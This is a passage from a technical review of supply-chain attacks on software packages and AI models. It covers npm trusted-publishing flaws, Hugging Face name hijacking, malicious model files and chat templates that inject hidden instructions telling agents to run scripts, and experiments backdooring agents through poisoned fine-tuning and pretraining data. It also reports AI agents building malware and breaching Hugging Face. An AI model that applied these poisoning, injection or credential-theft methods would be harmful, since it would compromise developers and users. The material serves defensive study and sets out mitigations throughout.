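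After Amazon's access controls failed, a syntax error protected its customers by preventing the code in a hacked AWS extension from running. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports that AWS first said the code had not affected end users, and only later acknowledged that it had reached their computers.

AWS found that the attacker had extracted the token for two repositories, its VS Code toolkit and its .NET developer kit. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, said in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* that the weak configuration existed "well beyond the two repos AWS mentioned", though Amazon had probably found no signs of an attack elsewhere. He also pointed out that no outsiders had seen the pull requests used to steal the token, so they can't check how the attack started.

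AWS has since made it harder to read memory in one type of CodeBuild environment. It still advises customers not to build outsiders' pull requests automatically, because the submitted code can use anything the build environment can access. It also tells them to remove write permission from build tokens unless the build needs it.

In both this attack and the Nx one, the malicious code tried to use an AI tool already on the victim's computer. Such a tool can often read the developer's files and use the developer's logins, so the attacker can write a short prompt instead of a longer program. Socket, a security company quoted by The Hacker News, warns that any program able to call an AI assistant "inherits" the assistant's access.

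### Genuine tokens for the wrong release

Under trusted publishing, a registry needs a rule about which pipeline runs may publish. An attacker who can start a run that meets the rule gets a genuine short-lived token.

On 1 June 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 npm packages belonging to Red Hat. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm checked the name of the workflow file but not the branch it came from, so the attackers could publish from temporary branches without touching the protected main branch. The malicious versions contained a worm that steals credentials. They also had valid attestations that correctly recorded the temporary branches, but nobody checked which branch was listed.

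A main-branch rule would have been enough in that case, as with the SubQuery attack. It would not have stopped the September 2026 attack on dforge-mcp, an npm package that provides an MCP server for agents, because the attacker had taken over a maintainer's account and could already write to the main branch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026), the attacker changed three lines of the workflow so that any change to that branch would start a release, then edited it again 14 minutes later so it could publish unattended.

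The first malicious version was broken. The second remained the newest version for about 36 minutes and had a valid attestation. Its malicious code ran only when somebody started the MCP server, and eventually gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The maintainer's account had permission to do everything the attacker did, and CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, found no software flaw behind the attack. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow.

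One stolen account can also give an attacker a way into many other projects. On 4 August 2026 someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a storage library with roughly 127 million downloads a week, and released a malicious version that contained a worm but had valid provenance. Within hours the worm had spread to more than 1,280 packages, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. It spread quickly because many build machines that installed an infected package also held tokens for publishing their owners' packages. The worm stole those tokens and used them to publish infected versions. If the machines that installed and tested packages had held no publishing tokens, the worm would have had far fewer ways to spread.

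GitHub, which owns npm, has added protections against some of these methods. If the owner of a high-impact npm account changes its email address or uses a recovery code, npm now makes the account read-only for 72 hours, according to GitHub (2026). This gives the real owner time to notice a takeover. Maintainers can also stage a package so that it waits for approval before release. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that nobody can approve a staged package until npm has scanned it for malware. Staging should help when an attacker controls only the pipeline, but one who has also taken over the maintainer's npm account might be able to approve the release.

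### Demonstrated weaknesses in trust conditions

Researchers have also found faulty trust conditions that could have led to similar attacks, including one in Amazon's own projects. After the Q Developer attack, AWS recommended that projects build pull requests only from trusted GitHub accounts. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (January 2026) disclosed that four of the company's open-source repositories had implemented such a filter incorrectly, including one that held the AWS developer kit for JavaScript.

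The filters compared the account number of the person proposing a change with a list of trusted numbers. But their patterns were "unanchored", meaning they also matched any longer number that contained a trusted one. For example, a filter that trusted account 12345 would also trust account 9123456. The researchers showed that an outsider could predictably obtain a matching number and gain administrative permissions over the repositories. Adding one character to each pattern to mark the start of the number and another to mark the end would have made the match exact.

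The security company Bloom found a flaw in npm's trusted publishing that exposed more than 1,500 packages to takeover. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that a maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish a package. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token for every pipeline run. But npm checked only the repository's name, which its owner can change or give up.

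Suppose a maintainer authorises the repository "shop/tracker" to publish an npm package and later renames it "shop/parcels". The old name may then be free, and an attacker who takes it over can create a repository there and add a workflow file with the expected filename. GitHub issues that workflow a genuine token, which npm exchanges for permission to publish. The attacker doesn't need to steal any credentials, and although the permission lasts only minutes, that is long enough to upload a malicious release.

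The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the attack worked only if the authorised repository had never published a version of the package, because npm began checking the permanent number after the first successful release. The exposed packages were therefore ones whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but never used it from the authorised repository. GitHub also retires some popular names so that nobody can reuse them, and Bloom says it excluded those names from its count.

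The exposed packages had over a million downloads a month in total, an average of roughly 700 each. That is small compared with keyv, but one infected build machine can be enough to start a worm. Bloom demonstrated the whole attack only on a package and repositories that it controlled, and says nobody knows whether anyone has exploited the flaw in a real attack.

The malicious release would also have had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. Users who expected the project's new name would have noticed the mismatch, but those who still expected the old name would have accepted the release because the attacker now owned that name.

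Bloom argues that AI coding agents increase the danger because they install packages without anyone reviewing them. Using data from dozens of organisations, it estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and nearly 350 on a developer's. These figures do not measure how many of the packages are malicious.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying after 8 July, leaving six messages unanswered. On 2 October GitHub announced a fix. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish a release, and the first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't say in its statement whether it also tied older configurations to their repositories. Bloom says npm's integration with GitLab has the same weakness.

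Cloud accounts had a similar problem. A GitHub pipeline requests access to AWS, Azure or Google Cloud with a token, and the token field that trust policies usually check used to identify the repository only by name. Someone who took over an abandoned name could therefore have obtained the previous owner's cloud role. GitHub (2026) announced in April that it would add the owner's and repository's permanent ID numbers to that field. The change applies automatically to repositories created, renamed or transferred after 18 June 2026, but owners of other repositories have to opt in.

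An attacker who creates a repository under an abandoned name today should therefore get a token that doesn't match an old trust policy, as long as the policy requires an exact match. A repository created under an abandoned name before that date may still get tokens in the old format. Companies can protect themselves by switching to the new format and writing the permanent numbers into their trust policies.

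## Incidents and demonstrations: replacing the model an agent loads

An attacker can also replace the model's own files. The replacement may contain code that steals credentials when a server loads it, much as a malicious package does. Or it may run no code and instead change the model's behavior, for example by making it choose tool calls that suit the attacker. Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory concerns replacements that run malicious code.

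### Write access to the model's storage

The embedded token that TrendAI describes came from Wondershare RepairIt, a desktop program that uses AI to repair damaged photos and videos. RepairIt isn't an agent, but like many agents, it downloads its models from cloud storage. Trend Micro's *AI-Powered App Exposes User Data, Creates Risk of Supply Chain Attacks* explains that researchers took the program apart and found a storage address, an access ID and a secret key inside. Anyone who downloaded RepairIt therefore had credentials to read and overwrite Wondershare's files.

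Besides the models, the same storage held source code, signed programs and thousands of unencrypted pictures from customers. RepairIt asks users whether they want to download its AI models, then fetches a zip file from that storage by name. If an attacker had replaced the zip file, RepairIt would have downloaded the replacement for every user who accepted.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-10643 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 9.1 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). Trend Micro reported it to Wondershare in April 2025 and had received no reply when it published its findings in September. The vulnerability record reproduced by GCVE (2025) lists no exploitation. Trend Micro describes what an attacker could have done with the models but doesn't report replacing one as a test.

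A read-only token would have prevented the replacement. Trend Micro notes that programs often contain similarly narrow tokens, which can write logs to cloud storage but can't read anything back. A digest of the model inside RepairIt would have let the program detect a replacement, but Wondershare would then have had to release a new version with every new model. A signature would have protected the models without those extra releases, unless the signing key was also in the storage.

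### Uploading a model to the attacker's storage

An attacker who can't get into a company's storage may be able to divert the company's upload instead. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates this on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for training and running models.

When a developer uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, Google's Python software generated a bucket name from the project's ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID could create the bucket first. The attack worked only if the victim had never used the default bucket in that region.

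Unit 42 created such a bucket, let any Google Cloud account use it, and set up a small program that ran whenever a file arrived. The program detected the victim's model after 0.8 seconds and had replaced it after 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the file about a second later. The replacement was a pickle file, so its code ran when the victim deployed the model, and it sent Unit 42 an access token. The token let Unit 42 read model files from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including a complete set of trained weights, and list the names of the victim's database tables.

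Google added a random string to the bucket names on 31 March 2026 and added an ownership check on 15 April. Unit 42 said it had seen no real attacks using the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Comparing digests would have exposed the swap. The developer's computer held the genuine file, so the upload software could have computed its digest, and Google's service could have checked the file it read against that digest. A signature made before the upload would also have exposed the swap. The developer's permissions were ordinary, but a rule that limited uploads to the company's own buckets would have stopped the file from going to an outside bucket. If the service's token had granted less access, Unit 42 could have read less afterwards.

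### Control of a model's name

Hugging Face identifies a model by two names, the author's and the model's. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) show in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an author deletes their account, anyone can register the abandoned name and publish a different model at the old address. Programs that request the model by name then receive the new owner's files. The npm flaw that Bloom found similarly depended on abandoned GitHub names.

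If the author deletes the account, the model disappears and programs that depend on it fail until someone takes over the name, which gives their operators a chance to notice. Operators get no such warning if the author transfers the model to another account before deleting the old one, for instance after a company merger, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one and the programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and requests go to the attacker's model instead.

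Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 tested the method on two cloud platforms. Vertex AI lets customers deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps and puts a green check mark beside those Google has verified as deployable. Several verified models belonged to Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, which is code that connects to an outside server and accepts commands from it. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it. The container had only limited access to the rest of Google Cloud.

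The researchers repeated the test on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent platform, and obtained the permissions of the Azure endpoint running the model. These would have given an attacker initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code after each test.

They also searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, including several well-known ones, that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, also offered several such models. A company can therefore receive a hijacked model through a catalogue it trusts without visiting Hugging Face.

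Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. A daily scan might still miss a name that an attacker registers before the next one. Saraf and Balassiano also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no change at either company. In September 2025, they wrote that the risk remained.

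Pinning the model to a commit would have stopped the attack, because the new owner's repository wouldn't have contained that commit. The download would have failed, leaving the operator with an outage instead of a hijacked model. A customer who deploys from a catalogue may need the catalogue to do the pinning. A signature check that required the original author's identity would also have worked, because registering a name on Hugging Face doesn't give the attacker that author's signing identity.

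Permissions in the customer's cloud account couldn't have prevented the download, because the attacker changed nothing there, but they would have determined how much the attacker could reach through the reverse shell. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that companies copy important models into their own storage after checking them. Companies then have to protect those copies.

### Models that run code when loaded

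On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog reported a set of credential-stealing models on Hugging Face. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested them. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent belonged to an offensive hacking system called ARTEX and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog didn't identify the person directing it.

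The first model, "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", was a fake with three ways to run code:

- Its configuration file contained a setting called "auto_map", which tells the Hugging Face library which Python classes to use for a model. The setting pointed to the attacker's own files. If the user had turned on "trust_remote_code", the library ran those files before it read any weights.
- Two pickle files contained the same malicious code. PyTorch, the software that many models run on, blocks such files by default from version 2.6.
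- The chat template tried to break out of the templating language and run commands. Hugging Face's library prevents this by running templates in a restricted environment, but some model servers don't.

The code collected the passwords and keys in the container's settings, along with any Kubernetes token it could find. It then uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that blocked connections to unknown addresses could have missed the theft, because model servers also connect to Hugging Face for legitimate purposes.

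Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine during a test. It published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. Five hours later the same account released a second model, "mistral-7b-utterance", which had no weights and no pickle files for a scanner to find. Hugging Face displayed no warning. The model's code looked for folders and database settings that appeared to belong to one particular model-serving platform.

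Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no real victim, and both places where the models were meant to deposit stolen data were empty.

Pinning a digest would not have protected a company that chose one of these models, because the files were malicious from the start. Verifying signatures would have helped only if the company also had a list of trusted signers. The simplest protection was to leave "trust_remote_code" off, which blocks the configuration route. ThreatRoundup also advises companies to let model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. That restriction would have stopped this code from sending out what it stole.

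Some loaders are unsafe even with the setting off. Unit 42 found that older versions of three AI libraries published by NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple could run code from a model file's metadata. An operator who loads models through one of these libraries needs to update it as well.

Some attackers rely on users to run the malicious code themselves. In May 2026 a Hugging Face repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, and copied its description almost word for word. The instructions told users to start the model with a script that installed a password stealer on Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though someone may have inflated the figure to make the repository look popular. A signature check that required OpenAI's identity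 would have rejected the copy, provided that OpenAI signed the original.

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent breached Hugging Face itself by uploading a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing pipeline: a loader that ran remote code and a template in a dataset's configuration. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the attacker stole cloud and other internal credentials. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

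If the attacker had replaced a public model, the replacement would have appeared under the same name and account. Customers could have detected the change by checking the model against a digest they had pinned before the breach or against the original publisher's signature. OpenSSF published a specification for signing models in 2025, although Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* states that models have no standardised signing or integrity checks.

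### Changing how a model behaves

In the known attacks that come closest to altering a model's behaviour, the attackers changed the chat template but not the weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were in GGUF, a format that stores a model's weights, settings and chat template in one file.

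Three of the models, from an account called timdedid, targeted agents. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a false system instruction, hidden from the user, for any agent that could run commands to download and run a script. The trigger was "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), so an ordinary question could set it off. These three models had 482 downloads, but that count doesn't show how many people connected one to an agent that could run commands.

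The other account, Mir2k, first uploaded two models with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights, where model software never reads. At first the program did nothing. On 26 November the account updated both models' templates so that every answer would begin with a command for the user to run, which would extract and start the program. The two models had 1,946 downloads by the next day, but copies from before 26 November contained the program without the template that produced the command.

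Anyone who had pinned an earlier Mir2k file would have avoided the new template, though the hidden program would still have been on their disk. As with the skills on skills.sh, a signature from the same account would have been valid for both versions. Limiting the agent's permissions was the most useful protection against the timdedid models, because an agent that can't run commands can't carry out the false instruction. Turning off "trust_remote_code" wouldn't have helped against either campaign, since the templates only added text to the conversation.

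The safetensors format would have prevented part of the Mir2k attack. Its loader rejects a file with extra bytes after the weights, so an attacker can't append a program there. But the format doesn't protect the chat template, which usually comes in a separate file.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another model registry. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) identified the copy without downloading it, because the SHA-256 digest listed on Ollama matched that of the malicious file. Companies can also search their own storage for the digests of known malicious files, although a file changed by even one byte would no longer match.

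None of these attacks depended on altered weights, so none is a confirmed case of an attacker changing a deployed agent's behaviour through its weights. Researchers have built such models in laboratories. Attackers may have had little reason to do the same so far, since a short script that steals credentials is easier to write and is useful immediately.

Altered weights would also be harder to find. The open-source tool that Düzgün describes looks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, and a model with only its weights changed would contain neither. TrendAI points out that people can't compare two versions of a model line by line as they can with source code. A digest from a trusted earlier version would show only that the weights had changed.

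## Experiments: tampered models and checks before loading

Researchers have trained agents that work normally until they meet a trigger, then leak data or run an attacker's commands. Others have tested the checks a company can make when it loads a model, measuring how long they take and what gets past them.

### Backdoors trained into agents

Early attacks used a lot of poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises BadAgent, one of the first peer-reviewed attacks on agents. It used three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. A trigger in a user's message could make the agent download a Trojan, and a trigger on a web page could make it buy a product the attacker had chosen. The attacks succeeded more than 85 percent of the time and never activated on clean inputs. But in the main experiments, half of the fine-tuning data (the examples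 used to train a model further for a particular job) was malicious, which few outside attackers could arrange.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, needed far less. One of their test agents, which resembled the invented shop's, called tools to serve customers of a simulated online retailer. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 4,000 recordings of a larger model completing such tasks. In some recordings, they put a trigger string in a harmless tool call, followed by a call that sent customer data to an outside server.

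The trained agent leaked data in 97 percent of the test tasks with 100 poisoned recordings, in 1 percent with 80, and in none with 40. This sharp threshold offers defenders little protection, because an attacker who can add 40 recordings can probably add 100.

The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a company that monitored only task success would not notice the poisoning. Further training that rewarded completed tasks raised one poisoned agent's task success from 35 to 45 percent, but the attack still worked more than 99 percent of the time. The training never penalised the agent for leaking a customer's data, because the leak didn't stop it from completing the task.

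The invented shop trains the lab's weights further, but this may not erase a backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues trained heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90 percent of the time on airline customer-service tasks and every time on web tasks. Even when later training stops the malicious action, the model may still recognise the trigger, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026).

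An attacker may not need access to the training data. Developers often let a strong "teacher" agent use websites and tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper agent on the recordings. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the output of one of the teacher's tools. The teacher followed them, and the recordings went into the training set. Training raised the rate at which the cheaper agent followed the same hidden instructions from 17 percent to 100 percent.

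The researchers also tried to detect the poisoned data with four guardrail models, which are language models that screen text for harmful content. On the directly poisoned data, the best one caught under 8 percent of the malicious samples and wrongly flagged half of the clean retail data. One guardrail did better on web recordings made by a deceived teacher, catching 69 percent with no false alarms. It still missed more than 370 poisoned samples, and about 225 had been enough for the direct attack on web agents to start working.

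A defence that examines changes in the weights detected every attack but also flagged at least 97 percent of harmless tasks. Its designers calibrate it on examples of normal behaviour, and the examples available here differed too much from the agent's real work.

### Poison in the original training data

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned models even earlier, during pretraining. At this stage a model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. They pretrained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with poisoned documents making up 0.1 percent of the text. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands.

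The poisoned documents looked like ordinary manuals, forum answers and change notes. They described a false rule that a certain command should run where a file path contains the word "anthropic". That command downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the model again.

The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. This counts a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 tries, so the success rate for a single try may be much lower. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each try, then:

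1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, which gives p ≈ 0.08

At the other extreme, if each prompt either always worked or never did, a single try would succeed 92.7 percent of the time. The 32-try figure alone is consistent with any average single-try success rate between these two values. It still matters because an attacker may get many tries against a widely used agent and needs only one to work.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 52 percent on the same measure, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 13 percent. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable but did not test any. They also tried a trigger made of ten rare characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. It worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 percent of the text, it still worked on 1.4 percent.

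| Experiment | Model | Trigger | Poisoned data | Attack success | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, retail tools | Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | String in a tool call | 100 of 4,000 recordings | 97% | Close to clean training |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | Hidden element on a page | 454 of about 45,000 steps | 99% | Close to clean training |
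| Hu and colleagues, ordinary trigger | 4 billion parameters | File path containing "anthropic" | 0.1% of pretraining text | 92.7% within 32 tries | Within one point of a clean model on general benchmarks |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | 4 billion parameters | Ten rare characters | 0.1% of pretraining text | 10.5% within 32 tries | Within one point of a clean model on general benchmarks |

In these experiments the developer unknowingly trains the backdoored model, so the developer's genuine signature would offer no protection. Limiting what the agent can do would still help. Hu and colleagues recommend running commands in a sandbox, granting least privilege and asking a person to confirm risky actions. Blocking outside connections would stop the retail agent's leak as tested, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that a backdoor could instead send the data through an approved channel,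 such as email.

### Code outside the signed files

An attacker can also change the code that handles the model's replies without altering the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tests an attack on two files that publishers often leave unsigned. One is the wrapper, a script that prepares the prompt and formats the reply. The other is a metadata file of settings that the wrapper reads.

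The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and puts two values in the metadata. Whenever the model replies, the wrapper changes the reply only if this condition holds:

Activate ⇔ HMAC(k, marker) = a ∧ H(W) = h

Here a and h are the values in the metadata, W is the wrapper's text, H is a hash function, and HMAC is a digest that only someone with the secret key k can compute. Splitting the condition is meant to hide it. A reviewer who reads only the metadata finds two meaningless strings, and a scanner that checks only the wrapper lacks the values that complete the trigger.

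The condition worked as designed on all 15 language and vision models in the study. On the five main models, the altered text appeared in 91 to 100 percent of replies. It still appeared in 68 to 82 percent after the researchers applied any one of four defences. When they signed the weights and packages but not the wrapper and metadata, it appeared in 75 to 82 percent.

A signature check that skips the altered files can't detect the alteration, so that lower figure shouldn't be read as partial protection. The paper attributes the variation to how software displays, reads and filters the output.

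The experiment's payloads were harmless changes to the visible reply, such as a banner or disclaimer, so it doesn't show how well the method could control an agent's tool calls. The attack is also limited because the wrapper needs the secret key when it runs, and the published files don't contain it. The attacker would have to get the key into the victim's private settings, and someone with that much access may have easier ways to attack.

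### Loaders that run an attacker's code

Before a model can run, a loader reads its files and rebuilds it in memory. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined two loaders whose documentation presents them as secure. One was the "safe mode" of Keras, a deep-learning framework. The other was Skops, which loads models built with scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning. Both avoid pickle and describe the model in JSON, a text format for data. The researchers still found six ways to run their own code during loading.

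A Keras file lists the model's layers by the names of the Python objects that implement them. In the first attack, the researchers listed a standard Python function for starting other programs as if it were a layer. Keras checked that the name referred to a function, then imported the function and ran it with the researchers' arguments.

Keras responded by accepting only names from a short list of trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers then found a function inside Keras that turns safe mode off and called it from a model file. They also found that Keras silently ignored safe mode for files in an older format.

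Skops asks users to approve unfamiliar object types before it loads a file. In two of the attacks, the approval step checked one field of the file while the loader used another, so users could approve something harmless and run something else.

The maintainers fixed all six flaws. Google's security team told the researchers that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code, and that nobody should rely on safe mode for that level of protection. The results show that a data format isn't safe just because it contains no code, since the loader may turn the data into function calls. They don't give a failure rate for the servers that run large language models, which mostly use other loaders.

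Digregorio and colleagues also uploaded their six attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face combines the results of four scanners into one label:

- Three of the malicious files received the label "Unsafe".
- Two malicious Skops files received the label "Safe", because none of the scanners supported the format.
- One file never received a label, because a scanner didn't finish.
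- Two harmless Keras models, uploaded for comparison, received the label "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold custom code.

One scanner recognised a malicious pickle file under its usual file extensions but not after the researchers renamed it with the Skops extension.

Such labels can affect how careful people are. In a survey of 53 people who had shared or loaded models, average comfort with a piece of Keras loading code rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on. The number who worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the figures may not represent the whole field.

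A signature check can reject a file that lacks a trusted signature without knowing how the attack works, but it must happen before the loader opens the file, because loading may run malicious code. A company that tries out models from unknown publishers can't require a trusted signature, so it should load them in an isolated environment without credentials.

### Checking the bytes as they arrive

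Checking a digest means reading every byte of the model, which could delay the start of each new copy of an agent. Kliukovkin measured the delay by downloading files of different sizes from storage in the same cluster. Downloading a 140-gigabyte file without computing a digest took 37 minutes. Computing the digest as the data arrived added less than 0.1 percent to that time. Computing it in a separate pass after the download brought the total to almost 57 minutes, an increase of 53 percent.

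The difference comes from disk reads. A processor can compute SHA-256 faster than the network and disk can deliver data, so hashing during the download adds almost no time. A separate pass has to read the whole file again. The test machine's 32 gigabytes of memory could hold much of a 14-gigabyte model, and the extra pass added only 7 percent for that model. The memory couldn't hold a 140-gigabyte model, so most of that file had to be read from the disk a second time.

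These figures cover only the digest. Kliukovkin didn't measure how long it takes to verify a signature. That time doesn't grow with the size of the model, but verification may require requests to Sigstore's servers.

Kliukovkin proposes checking the model in the helper container because the helper downloads the weights only after the admission check, although a single check at admission would be simpler. The admission check could look up the folder's current digest, verify a signature for it and write the digest into the specification. But someone could still overwrite the folder before the helper downloads it, and the helper would detect the change only if it compared the bytes it received with the digest.

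If a model is instead packaged as a container image and the specification names that image by its digest, Kubernetes' own software fetches exactly that content, so an earlier approval still applies. Two of KServe's delivery methods work this way. In a third, still under review, the helper downloads the image itself, which reintroduces the gap.

The proposed check would refuse to start the agent if a digest is wrong, the signature is missing or the verifier crashes. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the bucket could avoid the check by deleting the signature. Because the check is this strict, the attacker could stop new copies from starting, a drawback that Kliukovkin accepts.

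The check also happens only once. Another container running beside the model server might be able to alter the files after the helper verifies them. If the model server crashes and restarts on its own, it reads those files again, but the helper doesn't rerun. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin published the study.

### Checking the model in GPU memory

A later check could catch changes made after the download. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that computes digests of the weights after they reach the memory of the GPU, the processor that runs the model. Some data centres load weights faster by moving them straight from storage to the GPU, and a check on the main processor would lose that speed advantage.

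A GPU is fast at doing many small calculations at once, but ordinary SHA-256 processes a file in order. Sentry therefore splits the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes the blocks in parallel and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure that Sigstore's log uses. The publisher has to sign a digest computed the same way.

The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and took up to 26 seconds to hash on the main processor. Sentry's fastest design was 11 to 269 times faster, depending on the model and hash function. Gains were smallest with SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it. GPT2-XL required 54 megabytes of extra memory, less than 1 percent of the model's size.

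Sentry can also authenticate training data. Developers usually shuffle this data and mix items from several suppliers, so an ordinary digest of each supplier's file is no use during training. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which can be added up in any order. For two sets A and B with no items in common:

LtHash(A ∪ B) = LtHash(A) + LtHash(B)

As each batch of data arrives, Sentry adds its items to a running total for each supplier. The addition wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. At the end, Sentry compares the totals with the suppliers' signed digests.

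Authentication took 13 percent of the data-processing time for a set of images, compared with 41 percent on the main processor. For a set of text questions, it took 5 percent, compared with 76 percent on the main processor. Raising the number of suppliers from 1 to 128 increased authentication time by only 15 percent.

The final totals are available only after every item has passed through. By then, the developer may already have trained a model on tampered data and would have to discard that work. Data that a supplier poisoned before signing would also pass the check, as would recordings of a deceived teacher agent.

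The late check has a similar drawback for models, because a malicious pickle file would run its code while the loader read it, before Sentry computed any digest. Sentry also hashes only the weights, not the chat template or other files beside them. It therefore works best in addition to a check of the whole folder during download. Gan and Ghodsi measured speed but didn't test attacks or any model close to 70 billion parameters.

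### Signed weights and quantized copies

A lab's signature doesn't cover a quantized copy of its model, and whoever made the copy can sign a tampered version as easily as a faithful one. To confirm that a copy was made from the lab's weights, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* investigates how often this is possible. It covers GGUF files made with llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program, and describes the conversion as:

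Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantized file and W is the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets how many bits each part of the model gets. C is calibration data recording which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. M covers the other contents, such as the chat template, and E is the environment, which includes the program's version and its build for a particular processor.

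The environment matters because it can affect rounding. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and rounds after each step, it calculates 1.2 × 1.37 + 0.004 as 1.64. Some processors can do both operations at once and round only at the end, which gives 1.65. Quantization stores weights in small blocks, each with a scale, and llama.cpp searches for the scale that fits each block best. When two scales fit almost equally well, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, which changes the stored numbers.

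The researchers checked the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded all the information needed for an exact rebuild. The full-precision weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, and 19 named the llama.cpp release, but none recorded the full build environment.

The result of 0 out of 198 measures record-keeping, not whether the files can be rebuilt. GGUF has no standard field for the environment, so no file could have met the requirement through its built-in metadata alone. Someone willing to guess the environment could have rebuilt at least three of the files.

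To find out what was missing, the researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher. With only the information on the models' description pages, they matched one. They then supplied two missing settings:

- The exact recipe. The description gave only a general name, such as "Q4_K_M", but the publisher had stored some parts of the model with more bits than the standard recipe of that name. The researchers copied the real recipe from the published file.
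- The rounding setting, which controls whether the program combines multiplication and addition into one step.

With both settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs and servers, and five matched on ARM processors. The file that failed on both came from an older version of llama.cpp, whose output also depended on the instruction set of the processor that built it. The researchers tried six environments, but none reproduced the file.

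They also needed the publisher's own calibration file. When they recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the publisher's, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of weights). A publisher who wants others to verify a conversion must therefore share its original calibration file and include the file's digest in the signed record.

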